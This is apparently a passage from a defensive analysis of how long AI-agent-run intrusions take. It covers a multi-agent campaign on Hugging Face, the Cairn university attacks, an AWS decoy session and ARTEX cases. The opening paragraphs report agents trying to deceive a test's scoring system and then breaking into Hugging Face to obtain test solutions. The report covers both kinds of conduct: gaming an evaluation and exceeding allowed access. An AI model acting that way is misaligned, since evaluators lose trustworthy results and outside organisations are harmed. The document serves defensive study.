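For much of the campaign, most agents were not attacking Hugging Face. METR found that between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most activity on the board concerned ways to deceive the test's scoring system. Many runs, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, then ended together around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. The largest group therefore worked on Hugging Face for less than a day. If 500 agents did so for 12 hours, the total would be 6,000 agent-hours, or 250 agent-days.

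Some steps in the attack also depended on earlier ones, and extra agents could not skip them. According to METR, one agent found working Hugging Face logins on the morning of 10 July. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read data from the company's servers, and that afternoon another agent ran commands on them. According to Noze, the agents had full control of one machine by 19:53, almost three hours before they obtained the wider administrator rights. Hundreds of agents joined after the first could read data. They may have shortened the search for the next opening, but they could not use the stolen administrator login until one of them had found it.

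Most of the recovered actions failed, Fortune reported, but the failures did not necessarily delay the attack. When many agents try different routes at once, a failed attempt adds to elapsed time only if the next useful step has to wait for it. In the same article, Hugging Face says AI agents let an attacker test more routes and replace failed ones faster. Both raise the action count, but they reduce elapsed time only when one of the extra routes succeeds sooner than the others.

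Duplicated work and disputes used up some of the agents' effort. One coordinating agent, which METR estimates sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, reported "too many duplicate efforts". The agents adopted signals such as HOLD and STOP to avoid interfering with each other, but conflicts still occurred. The 1,200 agents posted an average of about 58 messages or files each.

The messages also saved work, because one agent's discovery became available to all the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But it had difficulty judging how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Nobody has repeated the attack with 70 or seven agents, so it is unknown how much time the larger group saved.

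It is unclear when, or whether, the agents reached their goal. Hugging Face believes they wanted the solutions to the test, and they did open five datasets that appear to be connected with its challenges and solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, and by 13 July they had found no general way around it. The campaign stopped that day because Hugging Face cut off their access. If METR is right, four and a half days is how long the attack ran before Hugging Face ended it, and success would have taken longer.

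## Elapsed times reported from tests and real intrusions

Published times for AI-run intrusions range from a few minutes to several days, largely because investigators time different parts of an attack. In a test, the designers set the end point in advance and can time every run, so Zero Energy has a median time as well as a record time. After a real intrusion, investigators have to choose the start and stop events from whatever records survive. The effect of this choice is clearest in a September 2026 campaign, in which AI agents succeeded against one target within minutes and failed against others for many hours.

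### Eleven minutes and sixteen hours

The agents in that campaign attacked universities in East Asia outside mainland China. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that they ran on Cairn, an open-source program that its developer describes as a general problem-solving engine. The operator gave them a list of addresses and told them to "obtain shell access", that is, to gain the ability to run commands on a machine. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* reports that the campaign began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. Amazon found the Cairn server open on the internet without a password and reconstructed the attack from the prompts and AI output stored there.

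The successful attack was on an application for analysing medical images. In about 11 minutes, the agents went from mapping the application's interface to writing files wherever they chose on the server, using a flaw that nobody had publicly reported. Against a database server at one university, they carried out 148 actions in about 16 hours, an average of one every 6.5 minutes, and never gained control.

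The successful attempt took 11 minutes to get a result, and the failed one lasted 16 hours, 87 times as long. The ratio does not compare speeds, because the 16 hours measure how long the agents kept trying before they stopped. With a different limit on effort, the same failure could have lasted four hours or forty.

The average of 6.5 minutes is also a poor guide to how fast the agents worked elsewhere. At that pace, they could have taken only one or two actions in 11 minutes, hardly enough to map an interface, find a flaw and test it. Either the agents acted much faster against the medical application, or each of the 148 "actions" contained more than one command. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) supports the second explanation, since it describes 148 sequences of operations.

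Model speed probably explains little of the 6.5-minute average if each action needed only one reply. At the median Codex delay of 6.1 seconds, 148 replies would take 15 minutes, less than 2% of the 16 hours. Even if every reply were a long reasoning trace of about a minute, inference would take about 2.5 hours, or 15% of the total, and removing all of it would make the operation only about 1.2 times as fast. Inference would fill the 6.5 minutes only if each action needed about 64 replies at the median delay. Long-running commands, waits imposed by a model provider, or work on other targets could fill the time instead, but the published figures don't separate them.

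#### Thirty thousand guesses

In a third operation, which also failed, the agents acted much faster. They collected about 80 real usernames, then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of names and passwords. That is roughly one combination every 0.7 seconds, or 5,000 an hour, more than three times the number of commands CrowdStrike estimates an AI agent can run in an hour.

A script or an existing tool almost certainly sent the guesses, since a model could hardly have considered each one separately at that pace. One model reply may have launched thousands of attempts. If each guess counts as an action, the password guessing was about 540 times as fast as the attack on the database, but it brought the agents no closer to their goal.

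The six hours also exclude the time spent collecting usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers, which could have taken minutes or hours. If the agents needed the list before they could start guessing, collecting it added to the total elapsed time.

#### Before and after the 11 minutes

The 11 minutes cover only one part of the route into the university's network. According to Help Net Security, the agents had already spent nearly a full day failing to break into servers. If the clock started with those failed attempts, the 11 minutes would be less than 1% of the time to the first success.

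The failed work delayed the success if Cairn ordered the tasks so that the agents had to give up on the other servers before they turned to the medical application. If another group of agents had started on the application at the beginning, the same 11 minutes could have produced a result on the first morning. Mynavi News places the database attack and the password guessing at different universities, so the two operations may have overlapped.

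The agents also needed more time after the 11 minutes to get root access, the highest level of control over the server, which they obtained in a later session. The title of *Root Access in 11 Minutes* is therefore wrong, although the article correctly says that the 11 minutes ended when the agents could write files. None of the accounts gives the time from the first file to root access, which would be more useful for judging how long it took to take over the server.

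A human operator then joined for one session, gave the agents a connection into a second university's network, which ran the same vulnerable software, and directed them towards other machines there. Amazon's analysts believe that the attacker used the same flaw to get in. If so, the second break-in did not require another search for a flaw, and its duration would be a poor measure of how fast the agents could find one.

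### Average times from a larger set of attacks

One campaign can't show how often attacks succeed in 11 minutes. NorForge, a cybersecurity company that discovered more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels in October 2026, provides data on a larger set of Cairn attacks. Help Net Security reports that roughly one in ten tasks in the largest group reached its goal, and the successful ones took just under 23 hours on average.

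The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report, gives a similar account. The operator began on 25 September with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and by mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites. Successful intrusions typically took around 23 hours. However, *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* gives just under 23 hours as the average for all attacks, including failures. It also mentions one project that ran for more than five days.

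The difference affects estimates of how much agent time one success requires. The table applies the earlier formula for repeated attempts, using a success rate of one in ten (nine failures per success), a successful run of 23 hours, and three possible lengths for a failed run.

| Average failed run | Time on nine failures | Expected agent time per success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 45 hours | 68 hours |
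| 10 hours | 90 hours | 113 hours |
| 23 hours | 207 hours | 230 hours |

If 23 hours is the average across all attacks, successful or failed, the total is 230 hours. If it covers only successful attacks, the total could be much lower or higher, because the reports give no average for failed ones.

The attacker did not have to wait that long for each victim, because many projects could run at once. More than 100 breaches in about three weeks is about one every five hours. By Little's law, 1,200 projects in that time means an average of about 55 running at once if each took 23 hours, or about 15 if the failures took only five hours. An individual company would still have faced an intrusion lasting about a day.

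#### Uncertain finish lines

The start and end points of the 23 hours are not entirely clear. Cairn organises its work into projects, so the figure probably covers the time from the start of a project until the agents recorded success. It may include periods when a project was open but nothing was running, and it probably excludes any time the operator spent choosing targets beforehand.

Agents can also report successes that did not happen, as Anthropic found in the GTG-1002 campaign. Reuters independently reviewed the Cairn activity and identified the victims, and several companies acknowledged an incident. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the attack reached a separate site containing only product support information. Reuters could not establish how much data the attackers took. The 23 hours is therefore best read as the time taken to gain access. Any data theft would have come later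 and may not have happened.

Snorre Fagerland, the NorForge researcher who found the panels, estimated that the campaign used about US$5,000 worth of tokens, or around $4 per attempted site. The low cost is consistent with attacks that spent much of their time running tools or waiting, but a cheap model could explain it equally well. The agents appear to have used a mix of the Chinese model DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code.

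Twenty-three hours is not surprisingly long compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy. The similarity does not validate either figure, since the models, targets and goals all differed. But it does suggest that several hours or a day is ordinary for an attack in which the AI has to find its own way in, and that 11 minutes is the time for one part of such an attack that went unusually well.

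### What the gaps between actions reveal

A decoy server usually records individual actions in more detail than a victim's logs do. AWS runs a network of decoys called MadPot, which imitate commonly attacked systems and record what intruders do. One decoy posed as a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI systems use outside tools. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) dates the public presentation of the case to 3 December 2026.

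The intruder carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every 8 seconds on average. It stole fake cloud credentials, tested them within ten seconds and opened a second connection to the server. It then explored the imitation cloud account and tried five ways to remove data. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) adds that about a quarter of the actions followed the previous one by less than half a second, and that the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed strategy.

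The average of 8 seconds doesn't show this pattern. About 23 of the 93 gaps between the 94 actions were shorter than half a second, and together they took at most 12 seconds. The other 70 or so filled the remaining 12.5 minutes, averaging nearly 11 seconds each.

If the five longest pauses averaged 49 seconds, the midpoint of the reported range, they would account for about four minutes, or a third of the session. The remaining 65 gaps would average just under 8 seconds. The figure of five long pauses is an assumption, but the calculation shows how a few decisions could take up a large share of a short attack.

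#### Bursts of commands

A gap below half a second is too short for most large models to receive a result, reason about it and write another command. The actions on either side of such a gap probably came from one reply, as a script or several tool calls. If so, the 23 short gaps mean that at most about 71 replies sent commands, instead of a possible 94, and the average time between those replies was at least 10.7 seconds.

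The decoy's log gives only a rough upper limit on the number of replies that sent commands, and the true number could be much lower. A script can contain a slow command, so two actions ten seconds apart may also come from the same reply. The model may have made other calls, for example to summarise a result, that sent nothing to the decoy and so don't appear in its log.

Two agents working at the same time could also create short gaps, especially since the intruder opened a second connection. But if the actions had come independently at random, with an average gap of 8 seconds, only about 6% of the gaps would have been shorter than half a second. A share near 25% suggests batching or agents whose actions were linked.

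The most puzzling interval was the 348 milliseconds in which the intruder read the descriptions of the decoy's tools and correctly used the one that supplied credentials. That is far shorter than the response times given earlier for Codex and Claude Opus 4.8, so a large hosted model would have had to be unusually fast.

A small decision model of the kind discussed earlier might have responded in time, as might a script that searched the tool descriptions for a word such as "credentials". The intruder could also have seen the list on an earlier visit and prepared its response. The decoy can record when it sends the list and when the next request arrives, but not what happened on the attacker's computer in between.

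#### Long pauses

At the Codex speeds used earlier, a model could generate about 1,600 to 4,000 tokens in a pause of 30 to 68 seconds, which it could use to review its failures and plan a new approach. This explanation is plausible because the pauses coincided with changes of strategy. But the agent could also have been running a command elsewhere or waiting for its model provider, or a person could have typed a new instruction.

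| Gap seen by the target | Likely cause | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Under half a second | Commands from one script or reply | Agents in parallel; a very fast decision model |
| A few seconds | One ordinary model reply | A slow command inside a script |
| 30 to 68 seconds | A long reasoning trace | Work elsewhere; a provider's limit; a person |
| Several minutes | Many model calls or a long command | Waiting for approval; work on another target |

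Bursts and pauses together are better evidence of an AI operator than either alone. A fixed script could send commands half a second apart, but it would have less reason to stop for a minute when its approach failed. A person might take a minute to decide what to do next, but could not type a quarter of the commands half a second apart without preparing them first.

AWS used a similar argument. It judged that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing error, while a fixed script could not have used tools it was not written to use. The intruder made no syntax errors in 94 actions. AWS still has only moderate confidence that the agent was autonomous. That caution seems justified, because a person giving occasional instructions to an AI assistant could leave much the same pattern.

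The intruder made no syntax errors, but it failed to remove data and then changed methods. The data were also fake. Real defences might have stopped the intruder earlier or made it search longer for credentials. The 12.7-minute session took place in an environment that AWS built to be attacked, so it cannot serve as an estimate of how long it would take to breach a comparable company.

The averages of 8 seconds for this agent and 6.5 minutes for the Cairn agents don't show that this agent was about 48 times as fast, because the actions were counted differently. AWS counted actions that reached its decoy, while the Cairn count came from the attacker's own server and may combine many commands into one action. A fair comparison would need the same definition of an action and time stamps from the same side of the connection.

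### Other fast cases

In November 2025, an intruder gained administrator rights over a company's AWS account less than ten minutes after initial access, according to the cloud security company Sysdig. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) quotes Sysdig's report that eight minutes passed between the theft of a login and the successful execution of code in Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs. That interval includes some reconnaissance inside the account.

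The eight minutes start when the intruder already has a working login, which the victim had left in storage that anyone could read. They do not include the search for it. An automated search might have found the login at once, or the intruder might have looked through thousands of other companies' files first.

Much of the attack came after the intruder gained administrator rights. Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* describes how the intruder used 19 identities within the account, added a new administrator, ran AI models at the victim's expense and later started a costly machine. The eight-minute figure therefore covers only the time taken to gain privileges, and the whole intrusion lasted longer.

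AI's contribution to the speed is also uncertain. Sysdig inferred from the style of the code, and from mistakes such as a reference to a nonexistent software repository, that the intruder used language models. This is good evidence that a model wrote some of the material, but it does not show whether the model worked during the eight minutes or wrote scripts beforehand. If the scripts already existed, a faster model would not have shortened the measured interval.

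OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* summarises an investigation by Sygnia, an incident-response company, into a slower intrusion. A single attacker used AI to help with reconnaissance, write tools and adapt commands to a large AWS environment, and then successfully extorted the victim. Comparing this time with the eight-minute attack has little meaning, because that attack ended with administrator rights while this one continued to extortion.

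In a case investigated by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the reported time covers an even earlier part of an attack, the selection of targets. According to Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack*, an AI system using DeepSeek performed "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". The hours are an estimate of human labour, so they cannot be compared directly with the minutes the system took. The reported time ends with a shorter list of targets. The system found three that ran vulnerable software and tried to exploit them automatically, but those attempts failed. The attacker took data from three systems and ran commands on 11 others, but these totals include both automatic and manual attempts, so they cannot all be credited to the rapid analysis.

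The next table lists the intervals for the main cases. A dash means that the accounts cited above do not give the count.

| Case and investigator | Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed time | Actions | Average gap | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy server, AWS | First counted action | Last counted action | 12.7 minutes | 94 | 8 seconds | Any search for the server |
| Cairn, medical application, Amazon | Mapping the interface | Writing files to the server | About 11 minutes | – | – | Earlier failures and root access |
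| Cairn, database, Amazon | Start of the attempts | End of the attempts | About 16 hours | 148 | 6.5 minutes | A successful finish, which never came |
| Cairn, logins, Amazon | Start of the guessing | End of the guessing | Over 6 hours | Over 30,000 guesses | About 0.7 seconds | Collecting usernames |
| Cairn, successful projects, NorForge | Probably the start of a project | Recorded success | About 23 hours | – | – | Failed projects |
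| AWS account, Sysdig | Theft of a login | Code runs successfully | 8 minutes | – | – | Finding the login and all later activity |

The elapsed-time column lists three attacks of about ten minutes, but their outcomes differed. One ended with the intruder in a fake system, another with the ability to write files, and the third, Sysdig's case, with administrator rights in a real account. Only Sysdig's case is evidence of how quickly an intruder gained control of a real organisation's systems, but that intruder began with a valid login.

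### Which times reach the public

The durations of failed attacks are much harder to find than those of successful ones, because companies have more reason to investigate a break-in than an attempt that achieved nothing. Help Net Security mentions another set of 25 Cairn operations, 10 of which breached their targets, but gives no durations, so its success rate cannot be converted into an expected time.

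The most complete records of failed attacks come from attackers who accidentally exposed their own systems. Amazon and NorForge could study unsuccessful Cairn attacks because the operators had left their servers open. In another case, Palo Alto Networks gained access to an attacker's tools and targets after an autonomous agent exposed them by starting a file server. These careless operators may not be typical. Those who protect their servers could be faster, more selective or better at stopping hopeless attempts.

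#### Records and large numbers

The fastest recorded time can be much shorter than the typical one. AWS reported that one new decoy imitating an AI system attracted an intruder 87 seconds after it came online, but the median was 107 minutes. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) puts the 87-second figure in its headline and describes the median as the time to the first attempted exploit. Computertrends describes the median as the time to first contact, which could be a harmless-looking connection.

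Random timing alone could produce an 87-second record, without an exceptionally fast attacker. If first contacts arrive at random with a median of 107 minutes, their average is about 154 minutes. Among 100 new decoys, the fastest contact would then come after about 93 seconds on average. AWS operates tens of thousands of decoys, although not all were new or imitated AI systems.

If the roughly 100 successful Cairn attacks in NorForge's data had also varied at random in this way around an average of 23 hours, the quickest would have taken about 14 minutes. Real attacks need some minimum time, so the quickest one might have taken longer.

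The median waiting time fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, an 11-fold reduction, but it does not directly measure how fast attackers work. Attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software also rose ninefold between the first and third quarters of 2026. When more attackers search the internet, one of them tends to find a new server sooner, even if each searches no faster than before.

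#### What security companies choose to publish

Most of these times come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe, and a fast attack is a strong argument for automated defence. The AWS security blog lists its account of the Cairn campaign alongside articles about the company's own security products. According to Computertrends, AWS also turns findings from its decoys into detection rules for those products. AWS therefore has useful data, but also a commercial interest in how readers interpret them.

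Sysdig described signs that an intruder had used language models. *AWS Compromised by AI Agents in Minutes*, from another security company, Vectra AI, attributes the same attack to AI agents in its title and describes it as moving "at machine speed". This wording doesn't change the eight-minute measurement, but it gives AI a more certain role than Sysdig's evidence supports.

Reported time periods can change in the same way. Akamai, which also sells security services, attributes all 17,600 recorded actions in the Hugging Face campaign to a two-and-a-half-day intrusion, although the actions span nearly four and a half days.

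Companies with a commercial interest can still report accurate times, and some publish failures as well as successes. Amazon disclosed both the 11-minute success and the 16 hours of fruitless work against the database. But a long failure can also support the case for automated defence, because it shows that agents can keep trying without rest. Companies have less reason to write about an attack that stops after an hour without a result than about a quick success or a very long failure, which are both striking examples.

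The decoy case was especially selective, since MadPot records nearly two billion interactions a day and AWS presented one 12.7-minute session in detail. Infobae mentions another attacker who used a team of agents to guess passwords, probe websites and devise cryptocurrency fraud, but gives no times. The detailed session is useful for studying bursts and pauses. To show how common its pace is, AWS would have to publish the gaps between actions for many suspected agents, chosen before anyone knew which sessions were fast.

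## Which figure matters for attack tempo

An attack is too fast for a defender if it reaches its goal before anyone can stop it. To compare the two sides, both clocks have to start at the same event. The natural choice is the attacker's first detectable action, meaning the first one that leaves a trace the defender could notice. Then:

**The attacker succeeds if time to goal < detection time + decision time + containment time**

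Detection time runs from the first detectable action to an alert. Decision time covers the investigation and the choice of a response. Containment time runs from that choice until the response blocks the attacker from reaching the goal. A defender who needs 10 minutes to detect, 15 to decide and 20 to contain can stop any attack that takes longer than 45 minutes.

The main measure of attack tempo is the elapsed time between those two events, because that is the attacker's side of the inequality. Step latency and action rate matter only when they change one of the four times. Against the 45-minute defender, an agent that needs two hours fails even though its steps take three seconds, and one that needs 20 minutes succeeds even though its steps take a minute.

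### Hours of failure before a quick success

The Cairn agents failed for nearly a day before they broke into the medical application in 11 minutes. Timing only the final minutes of such an attack makes the defender's position look worse than it was. Suppose agents make noisy, unsuccessful attempts for six hours and then reach their goal in 11 minutes. The time to goal is 371 minutes, and the result depends on when the defender notices.

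| First alert | Containment complete | Goal reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes after the first failed attempt | Minute 45 | Minute 371 | Defender wins by 326 minutes |
| 5 minutes into the final success | Minute 400 | Minute 371 | Attacker wins by 29 minutes |

Even an early response has to protect the machine that the agents attack last, which may not be the one that raised the alarm.

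A real attack on a company's Microsoft Azure account followed a similar pattern. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intruder with two stolen application logins. The intruder used one to carry out more than 300 successful discovery operations over about 15.5 hours, and the other to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations within 35 minutes. The main burst of deletion lasted about seven minutes.

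If the discovery came first, as the division of work suggests, the seven minutes were less than 1% of the total. Those 15.5 hours were probably harder to notice than the Cairn agents' failures, because successful requests from a valid login look much like normal application activity. A defender would have needed to recognise that this application did not normally list so many resources.

Destruction and theft also happen gradually, so a late response can still prevent some of the damage. The seven-minute burst contained more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts. If they were evenly spaced, cutting off the login after four minutes would have prevented about 43% of them.

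When an attack has two goals, defenders have a separate deadline for stopping each one. Airbus Protect (2026) investigated a July 2025 intrusion, not described as AI-run, in which the attackers copied a large amount of sensitive data and planned to encrypt the victim's files for ransom. Security software isolated the affected machines before the encryption began, but too late to stop the theft.

### Breakout time

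The best-known measure of attack speed is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and its move to another system. CrowdStrike introduced it in 2018, when the average was 1 hour 58 minutes, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. The company calls that average 65% faster than in 2024, when it was 48 minutes according to Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA y pueden requerir solo 27 segundos* (2026). The time itself therefore fell by about 40%.

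Breakout is a useful event to time because an intrusion is usually harder to contain afterward. While the intruder is on one machine, isolating that machine may be enough. Once the intruder has spread to others, the defender has to find every system and login it has used.

The 29-minute average covers criminal intrusions in general, not AI attacks in particular, and Expansión notes that CrowdStrike did not attribute the 27-second case to AI. The average includes only intrusions in which CrowdStrike observed a move to another system, so it excludes any that ended on the first machine. Individual times may also vary widely. For example, nine breakouts of 2 minutes and one of 4 hours 32 minutes would also average 29 minutes.

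Breakout time runs from an attacker's first access to their reaching a second system. The defender's time to stop the intrusion can start earlier, if reconnaissance before first access is noisy enough to detect, and usually ends later, when the attacker reaches the goal.

Some attacks have no breakout time because the intruder never moves laterally. CrowdStrike (2026) describes cloud intruders who use one compromised login to access several online services, often without lateral movement. SecurityBrief Asia, citing CrowdStrike's research, reports that a group called Snarky Spider went from taking over an account to removing data in under five minutes. A defender who planned on having the average breakout time of 29 minutes to respond would have acted too late.

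### Is there still a breakout time?

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, thinks AI has made breakout time obsolete. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO* quotes his speech at the company's conference on 1 September 2026: "When attacker has inference speed, there is no breakout time." IT Brew uses "inference speed" to mean the inference delay. Kurtz added that there was no time to deal with these attacks. Six months earlier, his colleague Adam Meyers had called breakout time the clearest signal of how intrusion had changed.

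Kurtz's conclusion needs three premises:

1. AI agents choose their next action at the speed of inference.
2. Choosing actions takes up nearly all the time between first access and the move to another system.
3. Inference is so fast that this time is close to zero.

Agents choose actions at the speed of inference, at least between instructions from people. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) describes attacks on more than 200 organisations by Vapor Panda, a group that CrowdStrike links to China, in which an operator sent the agents instructions in Chinese.

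Choosing actions takes up nearly all the time in some intrusions but not in others. In Erdem's penetration tests, inference took at most 31% of the run, while for some other agents it took 98%. As a rough illustration, if inference filled 31% of a 29-minute breakout, eliminating it would leave 20 minutes. If it filled 98%, only 35 seconds would remain. Kurtz's claim therefore holds only for agents that spend very little time waiting for their tools, and the penetration tests that measured tool time do not support that as a general rule.

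Inference also takes appreciable time. The record breakout of 27 seconds leaves time for only four median Codex replies, even if every command finishes instantly. An agent that needed five such replies would be slower than that intruder, who may have used no AI. A prepared script can move between machines in less time than a model takes to generate the command.

CrowdStrike estimates that Vapor Panda's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens in one intrusion. If each prompt contained 120,000 tokens, roughly the median in the coding logs, that would be about 11,700 model calls. At 6.1 seconds each, the calls would take nearly 20 hours if made one after another. The agents probably shared this work, and their prompts may have been shorter or longer, so the estimate gives only a rough sense of how much inference an attack can involve.

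Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told reporters about an intruder whose agents exploited 50 vulnerabilities and attack paths in one organisation within 10 hours. IT Brew quotes his estimate that people would have needed a couple of weeks. If the agents worked in series, they averaged 12 minutes per vulnerability or path, including any time spent on failed attempts. Ten hours is still enough time for many defenders to respond.

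#### The best evidence for Kurtz

A more modest version of the claim is that agents leave some defenders too little time for a human-led response. The strongest support comes from the attack on medical institutions in Argentina. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* reports that an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after defences blocked its first attempt to get in. Seventeen minutes later, it obtained five password hashes (scrambled passwords) from a domain controller, the server that manages logins in a Windows network.

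In this case, the defences worked once and delayed the intrusion by only 29 seconds. A team that took 20 minutes to read the alert would have been too late to protect the hashes. In his interview with SiliconANGLE, Meyers similarly describes an entire intrusion carried out in minutes.

But the same case contradicts the literal claim. The 29 seconds were less than 3% of the time between the block and the theft of the hashes. If the agent had changed tactics instantly, the defender would still have had 17 minutes. The defender could have started responding at the block, since it showed that someone was attacking. The hashes may also not have been the goal. The attackers stole medical records from at least one institution, and the report doesn't give the time that took.

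CrowdStrike chose this example from at least 15 victims. It shows that an agent can recover from a block in 17 minutes, but not how often agents recover this quickly or how often a block ends the attack.

### Where step latency matters

Step latency matters most when the attacker and defender react to each other. If a defender blocks ten routes one after another and the agent needs 29 seconds to change course each time, the blocks delay it by less than five minutes in total. A person who needed 20 minutes each time would lose more than three hours. Blocking individual routes is therefore a much weaker defence against a fast agent, unless it leads to wider containment.

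Microsoft recorded a similarly quick recovery in a separate attack. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that a batch of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the right version. Nobody had blocked the agent, so it was correcting a mistake, not responding to a defender.

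Neither interval measures step latency alone, because half a minute could contain several steps. The agent must also draw the right conclusion, since a quick but wrong change of tactics only produces another failure.

When access is short-lived, a small difference in step latency can decide whether the attack works. Suppose a stolen session expires after 60 seconds and the agent needs eight steps to use it. At 6 seconds per step, the agent finishes in 48 seconds, but at 10 seconds per step it would need 80, so the session expires first and the agent has to find another way in.

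A defender can impose a deadline on an attacker by disabling a login soon after its first suspicious use. If that takes two minutes, an agent with 6-second steps could take 20 steps, while one with 30-second steps could take four. Whether the faster agent reaches anything valuable in its 16 extra steps depends on what the login can open.

### Where action rate matters

A high action rate lets one operator attack more targets. Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations from one controller over 11 days, an average of about 18 new targets a day. If each attack lasted a day, about 18 would have been running at once. According to The Vanguard USA, CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of the organisations were compromised, although CrowdStrike's own report confirmed activity after the break-in at only nine. None of these figures measures how long a particular organisation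 had to respond.

Storm-0940, another group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state, used ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing program in which AI agents plan and carry out an attack. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) reports more than 151,000 failed logins against 327 accounts between 10 and 14 October 2026, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. At that peak rate, the failed logins would have taken about 52 minutes, so the group worked far more slowly for most of the period.

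Most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, but Microsoft found multiple cases in which the group went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. That interval is much more useful to a defender than the rate of 2,900 attempts a minute, because it starts near the beginning of the attack and ends close to a likely goal.

A high action rate can also help defenders detect an intrusion sooner, because a burst of requests is easy to notice. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which found that such tools "trade stealth for speed" but warned that future tools may be quieter.

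But a flood of alerts can delay the decision. Suppose one analyst needs 10 minutes per alert and so handles six an hour. If 12 arrive every hour, 18 alerts are waiting after three hours, and a new one will wait three hours. An attacker who produces many harmless alerts could gain more time this way than by using a faster model. Good software reduces the problem by grouping related events, so that 151,000 failed logins become one alert.

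Companies' own AI agents add to the investigation queue. Expansión reports that CrowdStrike found agents triggered suspicious patterns, including unusual logins and changes to systems, 2.5 times as often as people did. Not all of these patterns were attacks, but each could require an investigation.

### How long defenders take

CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule sets targets of one minute to detect a threat, 10 minutes to investigate it and 60 minutes to remove it. If the three periods follow one another, the response takes 71 minutes. In 2018, that response would have finished 47 minutes before the average breakout, but now it would finish 42 minutes after. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* reports that the rule no longer matches the pace of attacks.

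Actual responses can take much longer. On 21 September 2026, an AI agent broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a largely volunteer organisation that warns others about security flaws. According to the same Russian report, DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare a first response and nine more hours to contain the attack, or 28 hours 19 minutes in total.

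Detecting the intrusion in one minute instead of 19 would have cut that total by only 18 minutes, or about 1%. Preparing the first response in one hour would have cut it by 18 hours, or 64%. DIVD's case is a good reason to time detection, decision and containment separately, since a single "response time" would not show where the delay arose.

The agent gained full control of DIVD's helpdesk server "in seconds", according to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026). No human team could have responded that quickly. But control of one server was only part of the attack. DIVD described the agent as loud and messy, and said that network segmentation and its staff's work kept the intruder from going deeper. The response limited the damage, but the intruder had already read and removed some data.

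Microsoft's fastest published ARTEX case left even less time. An agent searched GitHub, a code-sharing website, and found a login that an application used. It signed in to the victim's Microsoft cloud account and began taking data from Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys. Help Net Security reports that five minutes passed between the start of the search and the start of the theft.

The victim probably had less than five minutes to respond, because a search of public code leaves no trace in the victim's own logs. If the search took two minutes, the defender would have had only three, starting from the sign-in. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that this was one observed case, not the average of the incidents Microsoft analysed. The case still matters for planning, because a valid login with access to a valuable data store removes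 much of the work that slows other attacks.

The table compares these attacks with both responses as if each defender could have begun responding at the start of the reported interval, which was probably impossible in the GitHub case.

| Attack | Reported interval | Time | 1-10-60 rule, 71 minutes | DIVD's response, 28 hours 19 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX, leaked login | GitHub search to start of data theft | 5 minutes | Too late | Too late |
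| Argentine medical institution | First block to password hashes | 17.5 minutes | Too late | Too late |
| Storm-0940, fast cases | Initial targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours | In time if the attack took over 71 minutes | Too late |
| Unit 42's case | 50 vulnerabilities and attack paths | 10 hours | In time | Too late |
| Azure destruction | Start of discovery to main deletion | Probably over 15.5 hours | In time | Too late |

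The 71-minute response would have come early enough to disrupt at least two of the five attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that defenders have no time. A response like DIVD's would have come too late for all five, even the slow ones. For an organisation that takes a day to respond, making decisions faster may therefore be more urgent than preparing for five-minute attacks.

### Automated response

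People cannot reliably investigate and contain an attack that takes five minutes. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* gives the example of a team that acknowledges every alert within its five-minute target, but the data may be gone by the time an analyst starts to investigate. Security vendors argue that software should act first.

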